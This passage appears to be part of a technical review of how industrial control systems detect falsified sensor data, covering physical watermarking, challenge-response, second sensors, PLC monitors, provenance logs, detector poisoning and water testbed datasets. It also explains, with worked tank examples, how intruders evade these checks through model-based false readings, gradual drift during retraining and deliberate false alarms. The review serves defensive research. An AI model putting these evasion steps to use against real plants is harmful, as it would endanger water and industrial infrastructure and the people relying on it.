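Mo and Sinopoli proposed the best-known method, physical watermarking, in 2009. It adds a small secret random signal to the controller's commands. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) develops the idea as a way to detect counterfeit sensor outputs.

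The tank's level normally rises 0.20 m an hour. Suppose the controller now raises or lowers the inflow by 0.04 cubic metres an hour, depending on a secret coin toss made each hour. The tank's base is 2 square metres, so the level rises 0.22 m or 0.18 m in that hour. The detector receives the result of each toss and uses it to calculate the expected rise. An attacker replays readings from an earlier day, when the tosses were different. The last column gives the residual, which is the reported rise minus the expected rise, ignoring noise.

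| Hour | Coin toss | Expected rise | Live readings | Replayed readings | Residual under replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.22 m | 0.22 m | 0.22 m | 0 |
| 2 | − | 0.18 m | 0.18 m | 0.22 m | +0.04 m |
| 3 | − | 0.18 m | 0.18 m | 0.18 m | 0 |
| 4 | + | 0.22 m | 0.22 m | 0.18 m | −0.04 m |

None of these residuals reaches the alarm threshold of 0.05 m. But under replay, every nonzero residual is negative after a plus and positive after a minus. If the detector reverses the sign of the residual in the minus hours, the four values become 0, −0.04, 0 and −0.04, which average −0.02 m. In live operation, the average tends towards zero because the noise is independent of the coin tosses.

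In the general form, a plant's state x changes from one step to the next as

x_new = Ax + B(u + e) + w

where u is the ordinary command, e the watermark and w the random disturbances. A and B describe how the state and the commands affect the next state. If Σ is the variance of the watermark, the average product of residual and watermark is zero in live operation and −BΣ under replay. For the tank, B is 0.5 and Σ is 0.04², or 0.0016, so the average product is −0.0008. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses this correlation to explain why a replay is detectable.

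### What a watermark costs

With noise, the detector needs many steps to measure the correlation. Suppose each hourly residual has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.015 m, and the detector raises an alarm if the average over 25 hours is below −0.01 m. Its false-positive rate is about 0.04% and its recall about 98%. A watermark half as large would need 100 hours for the same false-positive rate. Real controllers would change the signal much more often than once an hour.

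A larger watermark shortens the wait but disturbs the process more. If the controller corrects each disturbance within an hour, the watermark in the example adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the mean squared deviation of the level. Halving the watermark reduces this addition to a quarter. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, balancing detection against the loss of control performance. The usual measure of this loss combines the squared deviations from the target with the squared control effort.

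These calculations assume a linear plant whose response engineers can predict. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to some nonlinear plants and derives a bound on how far the watermark can move their output. In *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed et al. (2022) implemented a watermark on WADI, a physical water distribution testbed, and had to solve several practical problems to do so.

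### Who can still pass the watermark test

A watermark tests the whole path from the actuator to the detector, including the process, the sensor and its wiring. It can therefore expose a replay that enters before the PLC, which the PLC's signature would not reveal. It establishes that the readings respond to the current commands, which is a form of freshness, but two kinds of attacker can still pass the test.

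A watermark doesn't establish that a reading is true, because an intruder can leave the response to the watermark in place and add an error. If an intruder subtracts 0.10 m from every genuine level, the reported level still rises 0.22 m after a plus watermark and 0.18 m after a minus. The start of the attack would cause a single large residual, but the intruder could avoid this by introducing the error gradually.

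The other attacker computes the right response. Someone who can read the commands to the valve and knows the tank's base area can calculate each false reading with a single division. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and Garcı́a-Alfaro (2016) found Mo and Sinopoli's scheme inadequate against attackers who work out a model of the system. Encrypting the commands would make the model harder to work out. Weerakkody and colleagues discuss another defence, a "moving target", in which the defender keeps altering the system's dynamics so that the attacker's model goes out of date.

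### Challenge and response

The detector can also send the sensor a random number it has never used before, and the sensor returns its reading with a MAC over both. The reply can't be an old recording, because nobody could have known the number earlier. If the detector sets a deadline for the reply, it can also detect a missing one. Unlike timestamps, this method doesn't need synchronised clocks.

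This method requires an extra message for every reading and a sensor that can store a key and compute a message authentication code, but many industrial sensors send only a voltage or a current. It also doesn't suit sampled values, where one device sends thousands of messages a second to several receivers.

A defender can physically challenge a sensor that emits a signal. An ultrasonic level sensor, for example, sends a pulse towards the water and times the echo. If the defender suppresses the pulse at random moments, a genuine sensor receives no echo, so the defender can detect an attacker's transmitter that keeps producing false ones. To avoid detection, the attacker has to notice the missing pulse and stop transmitting before the sensor registers anything. NoiSense also includes a challenge-response protocol, based on the sensor's noise.

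An authenticated answer to a fresh challenge can still be false, as when the warm thermometer signs 35 °C. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) likewise write that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness" in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, a survey of networked robots, vehicles and drones.

### A second sensor on a separate path

Only another observation of the process can provide evidence that a reading is true. Suppose a second gauge measures the tank level and reports it over its own cable to its own recorder. If each gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.014 m. An alarm set to go off at a difference of 0.04 m then has a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. It would go off at once if the reported level were 1.20 m while the second gauge showed 1.30 m, but an intruder could still hide an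 error of a few centimetres.

As with any consistency check, agreement between two readings is weak evidence if both pass through the same PLC. Two gauges of the same model may also contain the same trojan. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank and an ultrasonic gauge above it are a better pair, because an attack that distorts one reading is unlikely to distort the other by the same amount. The equipment costs money, but the method works without cryptographic keys or support from old controllers.

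Hussain and colleagues cite experiments in which coordinated, physically consistent false measurements went undetected in substation protection. The experimenters recommended trusted independent channels and cross-checks within the protection logic. CISA similarly suggests that a plant may need a separate network for monitoring. A defender needs only enough independent readings to determine the system's state, not a duplicate of every sensor, as the three-bus grid showed.

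### A monitor inside the controller

SentryBus observes the wires between a sensor and a processor. Other researchers have put a monitor inside the controller, where it can observe all the network traffic the controller receives. Das, Werth and Morris (2025) built one for PLCs in a simulated oil terminal, described in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*. Every message from an operator station passes through the monitor before it reaches the control program.

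The monitor computes 14 features from packet headers and timing, such as the number of machines in contact with the PLC, packet sizes and the gaps between packets. A learned detector flags traffic that differs greatly from the recorded normal traffic. In the test data, it flagged all 28,828 attack samples and 97 of 135,352 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 0.072%. A second model then classified the type of attack with about 97% accuracy. The monitor added about 2 milliseconds to the PLC's response time and left the 50-millisecond control cycle unchanged.

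The detection results are strong, but the monitor doesn't verify any reading. It ignores the contents of messages, so it can work with encrypted traffic but would not flag a false level in a packet of the usual size and timing. It also doesn't inspect the sensor wires. The researchers tuned the detector on recordings of the same six attack scenarios used in the final test, so the results give little evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who imitates an operator station's normal traffic.

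A monitor in the controller could verify readings by comparing the voltage at the input terminals with the level the PLC reports. It would need its own connection to the terminals, because code like Stuxnet's could give a software monitor the same recorded values it gives the control program.

### Records of which program produced a value

Provenance records show where data came from. An operating system can log which program opened which file, received which network message and started which other program. These entries form a graph that an investigator can follow backwards from a value. For example, a level of 1.20 m in the historian should trace back through the polling program to the PLC's network address. If it traces back instead to a script that someone started from a remote login, the value is suspect even if it looks normal.

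Shibbir and Tosh (2026), in *ProvICS*, recorded such graphs on the supervisory computer and the PLC of a simulated chemical reactor. They also captured the Modbus messages and process values over 48 hours of normal operation and 22 hours with attacks, which comprised 32 events in four campaigns. In one campaign, an insider replaced the PLC's program with a version that lacked safety protections, falsified sensor feedback, then restored the original program and deleted the historian's records of the period. The useful evidence was in the programs' activity, since the network traffic contained little that was unusual.

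Shibbir and Tosh trained an autoencoder on each kind of data. Every row in the table has a false-positive rate of 1.40% on normal data.

| Data analysed | Events detected, out of 32 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 24 | 0.68 |
| Process values | 17 | 0.64 |
| Modbus messages | 22 | 0.76 |
| All three, with scores added | 32 | 0.91 |

Provenance revealed more attacks than either of the other sources but also produced more false alarms. The scores imply that about 63% of its alarms were correct, compared with 84% for Modbus. Combining the sources worked best because different attacks left traces in different sources, and an intruder who wants to hide has to falsify all of them consistently.

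The perfect recall warrants some caution because an event counted as detected if a single one-minute window during it raised an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1.40%, a 20-minute attack has about a one-in-four chance of being counted as detected through false alarms alone, if false alarms are independent. The same rate produces about 20 false alarms a day. The result also comes from a plant with one PLC and a simulated process.

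The experiment also measured how well provenance helps to detect attacks, but no test traced individual readings to their source. Such tracing would require detailed logs, and the PLC alone produced nearly 13 million recorded links in 48 hours of normal operation. This PLC ran on a small Linux computer, whereas many commercial controllers are closed systems that may not allow such logging. An intruder with full control of the operating system could also falsify the log. A false value that enters at the sensor has a normal history.

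### Which means establishes which property

The table assumes that keys are secret and that the intruder doesn't control the device that performs the check. "Evidence" means that the method can expose some violations but can't show that there are none.

| Means | Authenticity | Integrity | Freshness | Completeness | Veracity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC or signature | Yes, from the device with the key | Yes, from the same point | No | No | No |
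| The same with counter, timestamp and deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a trusted clock | Yes, losses become visible | No |
| PUF in the sensor's chip | Yes, for the chip | Only if its key protects each reading | Only with a new challenge | No | No |
| Noise fingerprint | Evidence | Weak evidence | No | No | No |
| Physical watermark | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence, strong against simple replay | No | No |
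| New random challenge with MAC and deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each reading requested | No |
| Second sensor on a separate path | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence, if the level has changed | Evidence | Evidence, the strongest available |
| Header monitor in the controller | Evidence | Evidence, from traffic patterns | Evidence, from timing | Evidence, from gaps | No |
| Provenance records | Evidence of the program and machine | Evidence, on logged machines | Evidence, from log times | Evidence, such as deletions | No |

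## Can a detector be built to withstand false data?

The concealment attacks described so far changed readings while the detector was running. An intruder can also change the records the detector learns normal behaviour from, and the effect lasts until someone retrains the detector on better data.

### Attack records in the training data

Most process-based detectors train on records that engineers believe to be normal. If some of those records come from an attack, the model learns to reconstruct or forecast attack data more accurately. The alarm threshold also rises if engineers calculate it from the training errors.

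The autoencoder for the leaking tank had a mean training error of 0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Its threshold was the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.0009, so a leak with an error of 0.00145 set off the alarm. If 10% of the training records had come from an earlier leak of the same kind, and the network still reconstructed them as badly, the mean would rise to 0.0005, the standard deviation to 0.00037 and the threshold to 0.00142, which a new leak would barely exceed. In practice, the network would also learn to reconstruct leaks better, so the alarm would probably stay off.

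Attack records can get into the training data by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list missing labels, misaligned time periods and careless merging of exported archives among the causes. In August 2026 they measured the damage on data from the SWaT water treatment testbed, using 11 detectors and three kinds of contamination:

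- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some normal records. The standard deviation of the errors is 15% of each signal's own.

The number of added or altered records equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The table gives each detector's F1 score after training on clean data and in the worst of the 12 contaminated conditions.

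| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of training records nearby | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Spread of angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
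| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance from a linear summary of normal data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to clusters of normal data | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits that isolate a record | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of normal data | 0.73 | 0.60 |

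PCA ranked seventh after clean training but first in the worst case. Random injection did the most damage. Even at 1%, it reduced four of the five best detectors to scores between 0.31 and 0.44.

The nearest-neighbours detector flags a record that lies far from its fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. A histogram, by contrast, summarises the whole dataset, so 1% of the records hardly changes its shape.

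The injected records and the test records came from the same recorded attacks, and some may have come from neighbouring seconds. The large losses therefore apply to an attack that resembles one already in the archive, and a new kind of attack might be easier to catch. But Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, which few plants have. A plant that calculated its threshold from contaminated records could do worse. Feature noise did little harm, but the errors were small and random, unlike those an intruder would choose.

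Nobody optimised the contamination against a particular detector either. This matters most for PCA, which appeared to perform best. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and others distorted PCA-based detectors with deliberately chosen training data.

### Slow drift

Retraining gives an intruder repeated opportunities to falsify training data, but plants need to retrain detectors because equipment ages and production changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites two datasets recorded at different times in the same testbed, where a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

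Suppose the tank detector has learned that the level rises 0.20 m an hour at the usual flows, and raises an alarm when the reported rise differs from that by more than 0.05 m. Every Sunday it retrains on the past week. An intruder who reports a rise of 0.16 m all week causes no alarm, and on Sunday retraining lowers the expected rise to 0.16 m. The following week the intruder reports 0.12 m. By the third week a reported rise of 0.10 m causes no alarm, although the original model would have flagged it.

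A fixed check would have exposed the change. With a surplus inflow of 0.4 cubic metres an hour, a rise of only 0.10 m in an hour implies a base of 4 square metres, but the tank's base is 2 square metres. Engineers could also compare each retrained model with its predecessors on an old set of trusted records.

Kravchik and colleagues calculated such sequences for an autoencoder. Their attacker controls one sensor, knows the detector completely, and sends the same false readings to the controller and the detector. The plant retrains the detector without any data that raised an alarm. In the simpler of their two methods, the attacker tries a reading halfway between the current data and the intended attack, takes a smaller step if that raises an alarm, and repeats this after the detector is retrained.

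The researchers added false sequences to the detector's training data so that it would miss seven SWaT attacks on tank levels. When the detector analysed two readings at a time, the simpler method succeeded after 1 to 11 false sequences. When it analysed 30 at a time, six of the attacks needed 5 to 39 sequences, and the seventh did not succeed within 300 attempts. The researchers retrained the model after each sequence, so at a plant that retrained weekly, 39 sequences could take about nine months. During that time, the process might change enough to make the earlier false data ineffective.

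Longer windows were a useful defence and reduced the detector's F1 score only from 0.85 to about 0.83. Lower thresholds also helped. The experiments used thresholds of 0.2 or 0.1, but a threshold of 0.05 would still have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data.

They also ran two models, one with windows of 2 readings and one with windows of 22, and raised an alarm if either model did. For the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed 8 false sequences against the short-window model, 5 against the long-window one and 62 against both together. The original training data was only as long as ten such sequences. The attacker knew the defence in all these tests, which makes them more informative than most. However, the paired models ran only on artificial sine waves, and the attack still eventually succeeded.

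The attacker in this study could replace the sensor, heat or otherwise disturb it, or alter its signal on the cable. If sensors signed their readings and the plant retrained its detector only on data with valid signatures, the detector would not learn from readings altered on the cable. It would still learn from the readings of a genuine sensor that had been disturbed, and from accurate readings of a process under attack.

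### Adversarial training

Another approach is to train the detector on deliberately altered examples. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generated such examples from SWaT's attack recordings. Their method finds the signal whose change would most affect a neural network's classification, changes it slightly, and repeats until the classification changes. They added 112,480 altered records to 410,400 normal ones, trained three classifiers, and tested them on the attack recordings.

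The paper reports up to 95% accuracy on attack data not used in training. But about 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 88% accurate. The random forest never raised an alarm and missed all 53,900 attack records.

| Classifier | Best accuracy | Attack records flagged, average run | Attack records flagged, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 95% | 0.1% | 59% |
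| Random forest | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 63% | 63% |

The paper's recall of 0.99 to 1.00 is the share of *normal* records that the classifiers recognised. Gradient boosting caught 63% of the attack records with no false alarms, a good result for a classifier trained without any unaltered attack records. However, Mustafa and colleagues had made the altered records from the same recordings used for the test, so the attacks were hardly new to the classifier.

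The study also doesn't measure resistance to concealment, because its test recordings contained no concealed attacks, let alone any by an attacker who knew how the classifiers had been trained. The FEVA-ICS benchmark and the study of delayed packets came closer to testing this. Adversarially trained detectors still missed most attack samples in FEVA-ICS, and in the delayed-packet study they missed nearly all of them when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

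Adversarial training can only cover the alterations its designers thought to generate. An attacker who knows which ones they used can look for others.

### Checking several consistencies

Erba and Tippenhauer's combined detector checks spatial, temporal and statistical consistency. It has two parts and raises an alarm if either part does. The first uses a linear model, fitted to recorded data, to forecast the water levels in seven tanks from 24 other signals, and accumulates the residuals with CUSUM. The second computes each sensor's variance over a sliding window and raises an alarm if the variance is unusually low, as it would be for a frozen reading.

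The table gives the recall that Erba reports on BATADAL, the simulated water network. In the last row, the attacker uses a second autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

| Concealment | Linear model | Variance check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Frozen values | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled replay | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Black-box autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

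The false-positive rate was about 1% in the first three rows and 3% in the last. The variance check caught no shuffled readings, since shuffling leaves the variance unchanged, but the linear model caught all of them.

Concealment made attacks easier for this detector to catch. It missed 39% of attack samples when the attacker hid nothing and at most 4% when the attacker used one of these methods, so an intruder who knew this would leave the readings unaltered.

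Erba excluded attackers who know the detector, because earlier research had found that a defence can at best delay them or limit the harm they do. When he and Tippenhauer later attacked a linear model of the same type with full knowledge of it, the model missed nearly all attack samples. Such an attacker could probably also get past the variance check by adding ordinary sensor noise to the false readings.

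A complete, unshuffled replay is a simpler threat because it satisfies all three consistencies, so the combined detector can detect little except the jump when the replay starts. When the attacker replayed only some of the 43 signals, the combined detector's recall was similar to the autoencoders', but it fell faster once the attacker controlled 30 or more.

### Inputs that are harder to falsify

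A defender can also change the detector's inputs. When Zizzo and colleagues added pump and valve states to a SWaT detector, an attacker who knew the detector had to falsify about one more signal on average, but could still hide nearly all the attacks.

The number of inputs matters less than whether the attacker can reach them. For the tank, a sensible addition would be the pump motor's electric current, measured by a meter with its own cable. An intruder in the PLC could report that the pump was off, but the current would show it was running. A second level gauge beside the first might add much less. As Kravchik and colleagues point out, redundant sensors protect against faults, but an attacker can often reach all of them because they share a location, physical protection and a supplier.

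The visibility margin could help a defender choose, but it predicted actual harm poorly on the hydraulic rig, so an engineer would also need to consider how each signal reaches the detector.

### False alarms as the aim

An intruder may want the detector to raise alarms. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, warns that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. They also distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes.

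An intruder can cause such errors deliberately with falsified readings, as in FEVA-ICS. Suppose the intruder disturbs the tank readings for a minute several times a day, and each time a worker walks to the tank and finds nothing wrong. After a few weeks, the engineers raise the threshold from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations above the mean error, or from 0.0009 to 0.0016. The leak, with its error of 0.00145, no longer sets off the alarm, so the intruder can now cause a leak like it without falsifying any readings.

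False alarms can also contaminate the training data. In Kravchik and colleagues' study, the plant kept flagged records out of retraining, which forced the attacker to move in small steps. If operators dismiss the alarms that an attacker triggers, and engineers add the flagged records back as examples of normal operation, the attacker can take much larger steps.

### Restarting a process on the strength of packet counts

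A false alarm does more damage when a machine acts on it. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to respond to intrusions by itself. Operational technology (OT) covers industrial control systems and similar equipment. They tested the agent on an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks.

Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts: one for all traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two for traffic between each PLC and the supervisory network. The agent can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and login credentials, which can briefly interrupt operations.

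The agent learned by trial and error to keep its total penalty low. In each period, it loses 10 points for a tank process the attacker has corrupted and 1.5 or 3.5 for a supervisory computer the attacker controls. It also loses 2 points for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank process, and 12 for resetting everything.

The researchers ran attacks on the emulated plant for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods to learn which counts accompany which attacker actions. The best version of the agent keeps 500 estimates of how far the intruder has got and updates them with each new set of counts. It performed almost as well as an idealised agent that was always given the true state.

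None of the three attackers in the tests falsified the counts. They explored the network in different ways, and one avoided equipment that the agent had recently reset.

Packet counts would be easy to falsify. They don't distinguish harmless requests from harmful commands, so an intruder on a supervisory computer could raise a PLC's count by requesting the tank level more often. A simpler strategy that Le and Stadler used for comparison resets a component when the expected cost of its condition exceeds a threshold based on the reset cost. If a corrupted tank process costs 10 points and the threshold is 3, the strategy restarts the process once the estimated probability that the attacker has corrupted it exceeds 30%. An intruder who could repeatedly push the estimate above 30% could keep interrupting the water supply without sending any commands to a pump.

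A sudden burst of fake traffic to a PLC might not mislead the learned agent, because its model assumes that an attacker has to scan, break into and inspect a supervisory computer before tampering with a tank. But scans and break-in attempts also appear in its data only as packet counts, so an intruder could imitate them in the expected order.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out another weakness. The agent updates its guesses using a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. An intruder who behaved differently from this model could mislead the agent without falsifying any data.

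Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety and that they plan to add safety constraints in tests on an industrial testbed. A plant could use part of the method sooner, because the operator console that Pogorelec suggests needs no automatic resets. It would show operators the estimated probability that an intruder controls each computer.

### A third answer

A detector that can output only "attack" or "normal" must produce one of them even when its input is doubtful. A better design would attach a trust status to each reading, based on checks such as signatures, timestamps and comparison with a separately wired sensor, and calculate the residual only from trusted readings. It would output "attack" if the residual exceeded the threshold, "normal" if it didn't, and "input not trustworthy" if there were too few trusted readings to calculate it.

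Suppose the detector again forecasts a tank level of 1.20 m at eleven o'clock and raises an alarm if the reported level differs by more than 0.05 m. The main gauge signs its readings, and a second gauge reports over its own cable. The detector trusts the main gauge's reading only if the signature is valid, the timestamp is current and the two gauges agree to within 0.04 m. The flow readings are trusted throughout. The ordinary detector in the table uses the main gauge alone.

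| Situation | True level | Main gauge | Second gauge | Ordinary detector | Detector with trust status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | No alarm | Normal |
| Drain open | 1.10 m | 1.10 m | 1.10 m | Alarm | Attack |
| Drain open, main gauge falsified | 1.10 m | 1.20 m | 1.10 m | No alarm | Input not trustworthy |
| Normal operation, main gauge falsified | 1.20 m | 1.10 m | 1.20 m | Alarm | Input not trustworthy |
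| Drain open, both gauges falsified | 1.10 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | No alarm | Normal |
| Normal operation, signature missing | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | No alarm | Input not trustworthy |

In the third and fourth rows, the intruder neither hides a leak nor causes a false alarm. The operator receives a message that the level reading is doubtful and sends someone to check the tank. An automatic response could follow the same distinction. It would be allowed to act on "attack", but on "input not trustworthy" it would only alert a person and leave the process under its ordinary safety controls.

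The fifth row shows the limit of the design. The third answer is only as reliable as the checks it depends on, so if an intruder disturbs both gauges by the same amount, the detector accepts the false level and answers "normal".

The most similar design to this one that has been tested is Sheng and colleagues' comparison of historian records with network traffic, but they used it only to confirm uncertain alarms, never to withhold a verdict.

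### The cost in coverage

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the design. Nothing is wrong with the tank, but a lost message or an expired certificate leaves the detector without a verdict. If each reading fails its checks 0.1% of the time for harmless reasons, a detector that needs three readings has no verdict about 0.3% of the time. A detector that needs all 51 SWaT signals has none about 5% of the time, or about 500 minutes a week. It would therefore be better to give separate verdicts for separate parts of a plant, so that one bad signal doesn't prevent a verdict on the other parts.

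Published scores would have to reflect these gaps. Suppose an attack lasts 100 minutes, and the detector outputs "attack" for 72 of them, "normal" for 18 and "input not trustworthy" for 10. Its recall is 80% if the evaluator counts only the minutes labelled "attack" or "normal", but 72% over the whole attack. A detector could raise the first figure by labelling every difficult case "input not trustworthy".

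An intruder can also create the gaps by blocking messages or corrupting signatures. The operator would at least know that the detector lacked usable data, which is better than a false "normal". But if the warning appears every hour, operators may start to ignore it, as they would any other false alarm.

The main practical obstacle is that most industrial networks still have no authentication, so a strict version of the detector would almost never give a verdict. A plant could start by authenticating the few readings that determine the state of its most dangerous process, and mark the verdicts for other areas as based on unverified data.

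### What official guidance asks about data

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 covers machine learning in operational technology generally, including anomaly detection systems. Much of its advice on data concerns training. Operators should know where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control, limit who can view or change it, and protect it against deliberate and accidental poisoning. They should also work with developers so that a data integrity programme covers their AI systems.

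During operation, the guidance recommends that plants log the inputs and outputs of AI components, monitor them for signs of manipulation, and include false inputs and poisoning in their threat models. It also recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Operators should also know the ratio of false positives to real events.

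It advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also calls for a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when an AI system performs below set thresholds. An agent that restarts a tank process by itself would need strong justification under this advice.

All of the guidance is voluntary. It does not recommend attaching a trust status to each live reading, or using a detector that has the option of giving no verdict. It recommends continuously refining models with new plant data to reduce false positives and false negatives, but does not explain how to establish that the new data is genuine. A plant that followed this advice without such a check would provide the regular retraining that Kravchik and colleagues' attack depends on.

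## What do tests in water and industrial testbeds show?

Researchers have tested most of the process-based detectors described so far on recordings from a few testbeds, which are working or simulated plants built for experiments. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers that proposed industrial intrusion detectors. On average, each paper used 1.3 datasets, and only a third used a public one. A detector's published score therefore depends heavily on what one recording contains.

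Two of the main water datasets, SWaT and WADI, come from iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Impact of datasets*, about 541 publications had used SWaT data by June 2026, and 194 had used WADI data.

### Four recordings

SWaT treats about 19 litres of water a minute in stages that include chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. It can send its output to WADI, a water distribution testbed. BATADAL is entirely simulated. HAI connects boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment to a simulation of power generation.

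| | SWaT (2015) | WADI (2017) | BATADAL | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Real | Real | Simulated | Part real, part simulated |
| Signals | 51 | 123 | 43 | 86 |
| One reading every | Second | Second | Hour | Second |
| Length | 7 days normal, 4 with attacks | 14 days normal, 2 with attacks | 365 days | About 10 days normal, 3 with attacks |
| Attacks | 36 or 41 | 15 | 14 | 50 |
| Data | Historian records and network traffic | Sensor and actuator values | Simulated SCADA records | Sensor and actuator values |

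The SWaT figures come from *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), by Goh, Adepu and colleagues, who recorded the data. The WADI figures come from iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the BATADAL figures mainly from *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), and the HAI figures from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026).

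Papers differ even on how many sensors and actuators SWaT has. *No Need to Know Physics* reports 24 sensors and 27 actuators, while *DAICS* (2020) reports 25 and 26, probably because Goh and colleagues' list labels one tank's level gauge as an actuator.

In 2019, iTrust also changed the WADI data, removing readings from periods when the plant had been unstable and correcting the dates in the table of attacks. The version used in *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* has 784,542 seconds of normal data, or about 9 days instead of 14. Two papers that name WADI may therefore describe detectors trained on quite different records.

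### How many attacks does SWaT contain?

Papers on SWaT report 35, 36 or 41 attacks in the same December 2015 recording. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses that number. Goh and colleagues describe 36, as do most later papers. The five extra attacks in iTrust's list probably had no physical effect, since Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) recall in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* that some of the hand-made attacks on the plant had no impact. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* gets 35 by counting each unbroken run of attack labels as one attack.

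Other releases under the same name contain far fewer attacks:

| SWaT release | Recording | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 7 days normal, 4 days with attacks | 41 launched, 36 in the dataset paper |
| June 2017 | 136 hours | None |
| July 2019 | 3 hours normal, 1 hour with attacks | 6 |
| December 2019 | 3 hours normal, 1 hour with attacks | 6, using malware |
| June 2020 | Four runs of 2 or 4 hours | None |
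| December 2023 | 105 hours | None |

The 2015 normal data also exist in two versions. The first includes an opening 30 minutes when operators were emptying a tank, which iTrust removed from the second. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* lists further releases from February and March 2026.

The length of the attacks affects scores more than their number does. Goh and colleagues describe attacks lasting from a few minutes to an hour, but *DAICS* reports that the longest lasted nine hours, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* mentions a ten-hour disruption of the filtration stage. About 12% of the 449,920 seconds in the test data are labelled as attacks, or roughly 15 hours. One long attack therefore accounts for around 60% of all attack samples. A detector that caught only that attack would have a recall of about 0.6 if recall were calculated over seconds, but only 0.03 if it were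 calculated over attacks.

### What the recordings leave out

Goh and colleagues attacked SWaT by intercepting packets between the PLCs and the SCADA system and altering the sensor values in them. In one attack, they switched a pump off and held a tank's reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) notes that the attackers usually did not hide the changes they caused, so these remained visible in the data.

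Erba checked which kinds of attack the three water datasets contain. HAI was not part of the comparison.

| Kind of attack | BATADAL | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false value, constant offset or fixed critical value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow manipulation that avoids an alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stale data sent to the controller | No | No | No |
| Full replay | No | No | No |
| Replay of some sensors | Yes | No | No |
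| Shuffled replay | No | No | No |
| Stale data sent to the detector | No | No | No |
| False readings from a trained neural network | Yes | No | Yes |

The two "yes" entries in the last row probably refer to recordings that Erba and colleagues altered themselves. They published this method in 2020, three years after the WADI recording, so the original data can't contain examples of it.

A high score on SWaT shows that a detector can flag attacks whose effects remain visible. It doesn't show that the detector would flag the same attacks if replayed or stale data hid them, and several high-scoring detectors failed once researchers added such concealment. On BATADAL, a high score also reflects performance against attacks that replay readings from some sensors, but not from all of them.

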